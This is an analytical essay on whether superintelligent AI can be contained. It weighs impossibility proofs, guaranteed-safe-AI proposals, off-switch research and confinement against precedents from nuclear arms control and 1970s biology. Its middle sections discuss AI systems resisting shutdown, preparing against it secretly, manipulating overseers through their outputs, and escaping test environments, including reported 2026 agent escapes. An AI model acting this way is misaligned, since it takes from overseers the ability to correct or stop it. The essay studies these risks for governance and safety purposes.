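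The proof relies on a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Some computer programs eventually halt, while others run for ever. Turing asked whether a single program, call it H, could correctly determine, for any program and input, whether the program would halt. He showed that H can't exist. If it did, someone could write a program that runs H on its own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts. The program would loop for ever if H predicted that it would halt, and halt if H predicted that it would loop, so H would be wrong about it.

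Alfonseca and colleagues then reduce the problem of detecting harm to Turing's problem:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm checker, Harm(R, D), which takes any program R and any input D and always says correctly whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
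4. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
5. Running the harm checker on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts. Since this works for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem.
6. Turing proved that nothing can solve the halting problem, so the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

The reasoning is correct, but it concerns a checker that must work on every possible program. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program and take in data as complex as the state of the world. Yampolskiy himself notes that their proof covers only arbitrary programs.

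The following month, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers never need to judge arbitrary programs. They choose which program to build, and they can choose one that is easy to check. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. The designers of a superintelligence could also leave out the ability to run arbitrary programs.

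Leaving out the ability to write and run new programs may be harder than CSER suggests, because it is part of what makes AI agents useful. Agents with this ability come fairly close to what Alfonseca and colleagues assume. A developer could limit how long each program runs, since running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within that limit. This avoids the halting problem in practice, but a program can still do a lot of harm before it reaches the limit.

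The theorem also allows for a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". Such a checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and block all the others. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would reject many harmless ones. Computability theory can't settle how much useful AI would be left. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly accept that approximate methods might achieve an arbitrarily small error rate. Their co-author Iyad Rahwan said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the result makes a containment algorithm "unusable", which the paper does not establish.

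Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. They reported in 2021 that nobody had yet proved which program with only five internal states was the champion. Two researchers had found the record holder in 1989, but nobody had managed to analyze about 40 other programs, and one of them might have beaten it. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge confirmed with a computer-checked proof that the 1989 program was the champion. No general method exists for finding busy beavers either, but people solved this case by working through the particular programs. However, the proof came 35 years after the discovery of the winning program, and a superintelligence would be far more complex.

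The same theorem applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. If the theorem alone showed that a superintelligence was uncontrollable, it would show the same about a phone. They reply that people's confidence in their phones may not carry over to superintelligence. That seems right, but then the danger comes from the system's intelligence and adaptability, which the theorem isn't about.

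Yampolskiy's side can answer CSER better by arguing that developers do not build their most powerful systems to be easy to check. Developers train large networks because these networks perform well, and accept that they can't interpret them. CSER grants that a complex AI system may be unpredictable in practice even if mathematics doesn't require it to be.

A harm checker would also need a definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone can write one in a precise programming language. In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman, wrote that the only serious way to make AI friendly would be to define friendliness mathematically and prove that a system would keep to it. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Legg doubted that anyone had "come remotely close" to doing so. The missing definition is probably a bigger obstacle than the halting problem, because even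 a checker that may return "unknown" needs one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed building AI systems that come with mathematical evidence of their safety. Their approach needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a similar programme led by Dalrymple.

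In a power grid, for example, the world model would describe how electricity flows, and the specification might be that no line carries more than its safe load. A powerful AI system could propose a plan for running the grid, with a proof that the plan keeps every line within its limit. A much simpler program would check the proof and reject the plan if any step failed. The operators would not need to understand the AI system that produced the plan, so much of Yampolskiy's argument about explanation would not apply.

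Yampolskiy argues that any mechanism for controlling a superintelligence would have to be at least as smart as the superintelligence itself, which leads to an endless chain of ever smarter controllers. Machine-checked proofs are a counterexample wherever people can state exactly what they want, because checking an answer can take much less intelligence than finding it. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs of famous open problems, and proof checkers, which are far simpler programs, confirmed them step by step. No person had to predict those proofs or be clever enough to find them.

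They help much less with the world model and the specification. A proof requires an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody has an exact statement of what it means not to harm people. The world model could also be wrong. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that any proof about a physical machine relies on current physics and could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. It seems likelier that a more ordinary assumption would fail. For instance, a proof might assume that a computer has no outside connection, and a technician might later connect it to a network.

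A safety proof also applies only to a specific version of a program. Yampolskiy's paper reproduces an argument that someone could take an AI program with proven safety properties, alter it to remove them and distribute the result. The proof would still be valid for the original, but an unsafe copy would also exist, so guaranteed safe AI needs containment as well.

For now, formal verification suits systems whose surroundings people can describe precisely. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers already use it for train scheduling, but they doubt that it could cover a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty. Better proofs make it easier to build safe narrow AI, but no one has yet shown how to use them to make a general agent safe.

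### Tools and agents

Yampolskiy's recommendations depend on a distinction between tools and agents. A tool can cause a disaster only if its user is careless or malicious, but an agent could cause one without such a user because it decides for itself what to do. In the April interview, he called nuclear weapons tools because a person has to decide to launch them. He said that creating an uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause a disaster.

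The boundary between tools and agents is less firm than Yampolskiy suggests. A developer can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent, without changing its weights, by connecting it to software that carries out its suggestions and reports back the results. Yampolskiy's paper includes a list of reasons for pessimism from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote that the advice to build tools and not agents "doesn't look tenable" and that the distinction probably misleads more than it helps.

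In his 2026 interviews, Yampolskiy says developers should choose one problem, such as folding proteins or detecting breast cancer, and train a model only on data about that problem. Limiting the training data works better than separating tools from agents, because a model trained only on protein data can't easily become a general agent, whatever software someone attaches to it. But someone could still use a narrow biological model to design something dangerous.

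He also claims that narrow AI can be safe because it has a finite number of possible choices, so engineers could in theory guard against every bad one. But a finite number can still be far too large to check. He gives a better reason for confidence when he discusses booking flights, which is that people know roughly what can go wrong.

In his paper, Yampolskiy also suggests combining many powerful but narrow systems, which together "may act as an AGI", or artificial general intelligence. He hopes this would keep people partly in control by leaving the general thinking to them. But if the combination behaved like a general intelligence, his own arguments about prediction and verification would apply to it. Suleyman's example of specialised AI, a diagnostic system that directs several general models, raises a similar problem.

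### Why not just switch it off?

Yampolskiy accepts that people can switch off today's AI. He said in April that they can "come in, shut it down, change software" as long as AI remains below superhuman level. He thinks this stops working with a superintelligence, because almost any goal would give it a reason to stay on, even if it didn't fear death. It couldn't achieve the goal once someone had turned it off. A sufficiently capable system would also foresee attempts to shut it down and prepare for them, perhaps secretly.

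Researchers have tried to remove an AI's incentive to resist being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that is unsure of U, the value a person would place on its next action. If the robot acts, the person gets E[U], the average of the possible values. If it switches itself off, the person gets zero. It can also let the person decide. A person who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative, so waiting yields E[max(U, 0)], which is never worse than the other two options. If U is equally likely to be +10 or −10, acting is worth 0 on average and waiting is worth 5. A robot that aims to serve the person therefore has a good reason not to disable the switch.

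The result depends on the robot remaining uncertain and on the person judging well. If the robot already knows U, it gains nothing by waiting, and if the person makes mistakes, the robot may do better by ignoring the person. Yampolskiy also quotes the paper's caveat that the person is the robot's only source of information about U, and that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

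In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues examined another approach, which was to make an AI system indifferent to whether anyone shuts it down. Haider explains that such a system has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to work to maintain the shutdown switch. If it builds a new version of itself, it may leave the switch out to save a little effort.

This shows that an off switch is part of the alignment problem, because whether it works depends on the system's goals, but it doesn't prove that a reliable switch is impossible. In 2012, Yampolskiy studied confinement, which could keep a system away from its switch, and considered measures such as letting the AI answer only yes or no. He now says that anyone who wants to learn something from a confined system has to read its outputs, and that a clever enough system could use those outputs to manipulate people. He counts the OpenAI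 agents that left their test environment in 2026 as confirmation.

People might also choose not to use a working off switch. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust AI systems or fear falling behind competitors. If hospitals and banks could no longer run without AI, switching it off could be a disaster. An AI system would not have to be superintelligent or resist anyone for this to happen.

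### What Yampolskiy concedes

Yampolskiy thinks that people are still in control but have little time left. In September 2026 he told The Great Simplification that recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he did not know how long it would take. He also warned that a capable enough system could escape during testing, so companies may be wrong to think of release as the dangerous moment.

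He sees value in imperfect safeguards and in delay. He said that confinement "buys you time", and in his 2020 paper he told safety researchers not to give up, because they can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. He also recommended in the paper that limited moratoriums be considered. By 2026 he was saying that "a pause is not enough" and that nobody should ever build general superintelligence. Asked whether shortages of energy and money might hold AI back, he doubted that they would provide "decades of thinking time".

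Yampolskiy would keep narrow AI, which he expects to deliver most of the economic and medical benefits that companies promise from superintelligence. This is an economic claim that his impossibility arguments do not cover. Companies are pursuing general systems partly because they hope to replace human labour across the economy, and a collection of separate tools may not do that.

Yampolskiy says that a ban should be easy because not building something takes no effort. That is true for a single laboratory, but a permanent worldwide ban would have to hold against every company and government for as long as anyone could build a superintelligence. This begins to resemble the perpetual safety machine that he calls impossible. Part of his answer is that people have roughly equal intelligence, so a group of them can restrain any one person, but no group could restrain something far smarter than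 all of them. He also thinks that only the United States and China can currently build the most powerful systems, and that the leaders of both would lose their own power to a superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes a related point from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who said that if researchers found alignment to be impossible, the discovery could help people agree not to build dangerous systems, since nobody wants an AI that works against them.

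## Nuclear weapons and the limits on their spread

Since 1946 governments have tried to put nuclear weapons under the kind of worldwide limits that Yampolskiy wants for superintelligence. They have done much better at keeping the weapons from new owners than at getting existing owners to give them up. Their record is probably the best historical evidence that people can contain a dangerous technology, but much of the success comes from physical properties of uranium and plutonium that AI doesn't share.

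### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, how to control atomic energy. The committee's consultants, led by David Lilienthal, considered having every country promise not to build bombs and sending inspectors to check. They saw "no prospect for security" in a system that relied on inspection alone, according to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. They wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any country caught running such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the plant was for.

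The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, telling delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Baruch added fixed penalties for violations and a rule that no country could use its UN veto to escape them, both of which the consultants had avoided. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

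The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan was "a dead letter", in the words of the US Department of Energy's history.

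Some AI researchers blame the plan's failure on its unfairness. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to view any AI agreement the same way if it locks in one country's lead.

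That is a sensible warning, but the Soviet documents suggest that a fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He approved a proposal for international inspection in November 1946, but only after an adviser warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either.

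Still, governments did discuss it, which is remarkable. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose work Hatz also reviews, describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which the shock of the bomb made extreme proposals seem reasonable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb during that period, in 1949.

### Kennedy's warning

By 1963, Britain and France had also tested bombs. When a reporter asked President Kennedy that year whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests, Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*). He thought a president in the 1970s might have to face as many as 25.

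By 1975 only China and India had followed the first four nuclear states in testing a device, and Israel had probably built one in secret. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks armaments, counts nine nuclear-armed states today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

Nobody knows how many countries would have built bombs without any treaties, so arms control may not account for the whole difference between 25 and nine. Kennedy was also arguing for a treaty, and his numbers described what might happen if the negotiations failed. The negotiations partly succeeded a few months later, when the three main nuclear powers agreed to stop all tests except those underground. Technical difficulty can't explain the whole difference, though, because countries such as Japan, Germany and Canada have long had the industry to build a bomb and have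 chosen not to.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check its nuclear material. In return, members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and any member can leave with three months' notice.

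Nearly every country joined the treaty, even though it openly locks in the lead of five countries, an arrangement that critics of the Baruch Plan say a rival will not accept. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from keeping others out. Weaker countries also gained, because a country that gave up the bomb had better reason to expect that its neighbours would too. An unequal agreement can therefore last if the weaker parties prefer it to no agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

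### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections, works a little like a financial auditor. The operator of a plant declares what it holds, receives and ships. Inspectors take measurements, count fuel assemblies, and check seals and cameras. Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should now hold 90 kg. If inspectors find only 82 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for.

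The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming everything else is ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
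|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
| Either, inside used reactor fuel | As for the metal | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times determine how often inspectors need to visit. Inspectors who come once a year might catch the theft of low-enriched uranium in time, but a country could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts within days.

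Accounting for nuclear material is harder at large plants. If a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1%, the error alone amounts to a significant quantity. Some material also gets stuck in pipes and filters. A dishonest operator can take a little at a time, overstate waste, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another site during inspections.

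The 8 kg threshold is also open to question. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would need to inspect plutonium about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, so its members have a financial reason to keep the threshold at 8 kg.

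Material that a country never declares is a bigger problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the IAEA checked its declared sites. The agency, which had mostly checked that declarations were correct, now also had to check that they were complete. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

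Iran shows what happens when inspectors lose access altogether. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% in June 2025, just as Israel and the United States began bombing its nuclear sites. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size or location. Iran has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, so Iran might need much longer to build a bomb than the table suggests. But inspectors are supposed to notice missing material within weeks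 or months, and by November 2026 they had gone 17 months without being able to check.

Inspections are also most limited in the countries that have nuclear weapons. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. But the safeguards covered only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers. North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

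### Who stopped and who didn't

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme two years later, and inspectors went through old production records to check that no enriched uranium was missing. By then the Cold War had ended, fighting on South Africa's borders had eased, and the apartheid government was nearing its end, so the country had much less use for the bomb than when it started the programme.

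Many more countries stopped before they had a weapon. Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up theirs under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil ended rival programmes around 1990 and now inspect each other's nuclear material, as Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) records. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads left on their territory. Treaties and inspections helped these countries prove they had stopped, but the decision to stop usually depended on a change in their security or an ally with leverage over them.

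North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors' measurements did not match its plutonium declaration. The accounting had worked, but other governments never found an acceptable way to make North Korea stop. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan is a more useful precedent for AI, because it dealt largely in information. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a uranium enrichment company. He copied designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and took them to Pakistan. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The drawings spread despite guards and customs officers, but a buyer still had to obtain thousands of precisely made machines and keep them running together for months.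 Libya had not done this by 2003, when Western governments intercepted a shipment of parts and the Libyan government gave up the programme. Someone who steals the weights of an AI model has the finished product and only needs enough computers to run it.

### Near-accidents

Keeping the number of nuclear states small does not stop those states from making mistakes. In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of its arming steps on the way down, and an engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1979 data from a training exercise made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 reflected sunlight caused Soviet satellites to report five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false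 alarm because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles.

No bomb went off and nobody launched a missile, so the safeguards arguably worked each time. But eighty years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of getting through eighty years would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45%. The record is therefore compatible with a risk that few people would accept from a power station. It does count against much higher figures, since a 5% yearly risk would leave less than a 2% chance of lasting this long.

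A risk of 1% a year would also leave only about a 5% chance of getting through three centuries. The nuclear record offers some comfort to someone who wants to manage a danger for a few decades, but much less to anyone who, like Yampolskiy, thinks control has to be permanent.

### Arms control in 2026

The United States and Russia no longer have a treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. But President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits, and there were still no negotiations by December, according to the Arms Control Association's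 *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The US government wants China to take part, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and that Putin acknowledged nobody would be forced to comply. The Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, pointed out that their countries had been holding such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

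The NPT is under strain too. In May 2026 its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, largely because of a dispute over Iran. The conference's president called the failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in a year, to 9,745. The world total, which includes retired warheads, is 12,187, down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

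The limits on existing nuclear powers have largely lapsed, but the rule against new ones still mostly holds. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons did so partly in return for the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. The longer the nuclear powers ignore that promise, the less reason those countries have to stay non-nuclear.

### Two readings of the same record

People who think AI can be contained point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons after eighty years, despite the weapons' enormous military value. Suleyman considers this a partial success for containment. Inspections, export controls, alliances and pressure each helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons without a perfect solution, and he hopes his ten steps will work similarly for AI.

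The doubters reply that this depended on luck, and that nuclear weapons are, in Yampolskiy's terms, tools and not agents. Petrov had a few minutes to doubt a faulty warning system that had no aims of its own, whereas a superintelligence might try to fool the people overseeing it.

Nine owners is a fairly good result for nuclear weapons. But if Yampolskiy is right that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough for a disaster, nine owners of superintelligence would mean nine chances of disaster. The Baruch Plan tried to ensure that no country had the bomb, but it failed. Nuclear history therefore gives some support to Suleyman's hope of limiting a technology, but very little to the hope that every government will give one up once somebody has built it. It is less informative about whether governments could agree never to build a technology, because the United States already had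 the bomb when negotiations began.

Researchers disagree about how much can be learned from comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Critics point out that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes faster than international institutions can. There has also been no AI disaster like Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, because researchers mostly don't use it to copy nuclear institutions. They use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures, and to show that governments have taken very ambitious proposals seriously before.

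Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on vital AI infrastructure would deter any country from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Deterrence can apply to AI, but it only works if rivals notice a bid for dominance in time.

The history of secrecy is less encouraging. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got key ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concludes that an AI developer should not put off safety work until just before it builds a powerful system and count on secrecy for time to finish, because its rivals would probably be close behind.

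The comparison is weakest on inspection. Many of the works in the review discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most doubt that anyone could copy the agency directly, since software is much harder to track than uranium. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful and argues that inspectors could make the problem manageable by monitoring AI chips. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and monitoring them does little good once someone has released a trained model's weights.

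Hatz's favourable verdict partly reflects which works the review includes. The review covers only works that discuss nuclear history in some depth and draw recommendations from it, and researchers who find the comparison useless are unlikely to write one. The review shows well enough how people use nuclear history, but it can't show that this improves their conclusions.

### How nuclear weapons answer the five questions

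Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons mainly means controlling plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Bomb designs and centrifuge drawings have leaked, but nobody can build a bomb without one of these materials. Both are hard to make, and inspectors can weigh them. This is the biggest advantage nuclear inspectors have over anyone trying to contain AI.

Perhaps several dozen countries could build a nuclear bomb if they were determined to, more than have done so, but no private group has ever produced its own bomb material. Inspectors deal with governments, which have fixed territory and can be hurt by sanctions.

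Other countries can often detect a breach in time if inspectors have access. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration 14 years before its first nuclear test, but they missed Iraq's secret programme, and today they can't say where Iran's uranium is.

How much countries give up by forgoing nuclear weapons varies a great deal. Japan and Germany give up little because the United States has promised to defend them, and they can still generate nuclear power. Ukraine returned its Soviet warheads in exchange for assurances that Russia later broke. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, was overthrown and killed eight years after giving up his programme, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons. An AI company that holds back and falls behind has nobody to protect it as the United States protects Japan and Germany.

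Accidents and false alarms involving nuclear weapons can bring people close to disaster, but the weapons do not act by themselves or resist the people guarding them. Eighty years of guarding them therefore provide almost no evidence about whether people could guard something that resists.

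## Genetic engineering and biological weapons

Biologists and governments tried to control dangerous biology in the 1970s. The biologists paused some genetic experiments for seven months, agreed on safety rules and went back to work. Governments banned biological weapons completely but set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge new weapons programme. In one respect these cases resemble AI more closely than nuclear weapons do, because an escaped microbe can copy itself.

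### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called him to object, because the virus might also cause cancer in people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Berg at first dismissed the worry but dropped the experiment after discussing it with colleagues. By 1973 other researchers had made it much easier to produce recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, so many more laboratories could attempt such experiments.

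In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. Berg and his ten co-signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested against the voluntary pause, but everyone observed it.

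### Safeguards matched to risk

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes an argumentative meeting. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without the strict rules one working group had proposed. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable if an experiment went wrong, which made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Only four or five people voted against the final statement.

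The participants agreed that most of the research should resume, with stronger precautions for riskier experiments. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels:

| Risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
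| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that draws air into the room, and microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and thoroughly tested weakened microbes |

They also listed experiments that nobody should yet do at any level, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Biologists call all these barriers "containment", but the barriers are closer to what AI researchers mean by "confinement".

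The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. These combined physical barriers with biological ones. For some experiments, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The scientists didn't want to rely on weakened bacteria alone, because a litre of dense culture can hold around a trillion bacteria, and spilling it could still leave some 10,000 survivors.

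Fredrickson, who ran NIH when it issued the guidelines, writes that the agency did not substantially relax the Asilomar rules until the end of 1978. By then researchers had found little sign of the dangers they had feared. By the early 1980s NIH had left most of the remaining oversight to universities and other local institutions.

### Why the biologists kept to the rules

The field was small enough that one meeting could bring together researchers from most of its leading laboratories, and the people asking for restraint were among its most respected scientists. The pause they asked for was also fairly modest, since it covered only certain experiments and everyone could see that it might end at the conference.

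The later rules were harder to ignore because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withdraw its support from anyone who broke them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that institutions still have to follow the guidelines to receive NIH money, and that companies without NIH funding complied voluntarily. Congress considered bills to regulate the research but passed none. The prospect of such laws gave scientists another reason to police themselves.

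### Weapons and public consent

The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. In his opening remarks, the virologist David Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to discuss that. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons. The organisers left the call out, and Baltimore explained that some participants considered it a question of free inquiry.

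South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers said they excluded weapons because a treaty already covered them. Cobb's account makes this doubtful, because Baltimore was still suggesting such a treaty after the conference. An American arms control official then told him that the 1972 convention also applied to new weapons.

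Critics also objected that scientists were setting the rules for their own work. In an open letter to the conference, the activist group Science for the People wrote that biologists could not wisely regulate the research alone and asked them to continue the pause until the public had a say. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the geneticist Roy Curtiss later told an NIH hearing that people might think the scientists advising on the rules had vested interests. Other critics at the hearing worried that the rules would not bind privately funded researchers.

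GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that 49 organisations challenged the legitimacy of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, arguing that scientists should not regulate themselves. GMWatch campaigns against genetic engineering, but its complaint about self-regulation doesn't depend on the technology being dangerous. Public involvement doesn't have to stop research. In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments and asked a board of residents to study them. The board recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra precautions.

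### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature, and it took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but allows them to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, such as developing vaccines. Whether a laboratory is legal can therefore depend on what its staff intend to do with the microbes.

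This makes inspection much harder than it is for nuclear weapons, where inspectors can weigh plutonium and check whether any is missing. A tiny sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, and a factory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The convention did not set up an inspection agency. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

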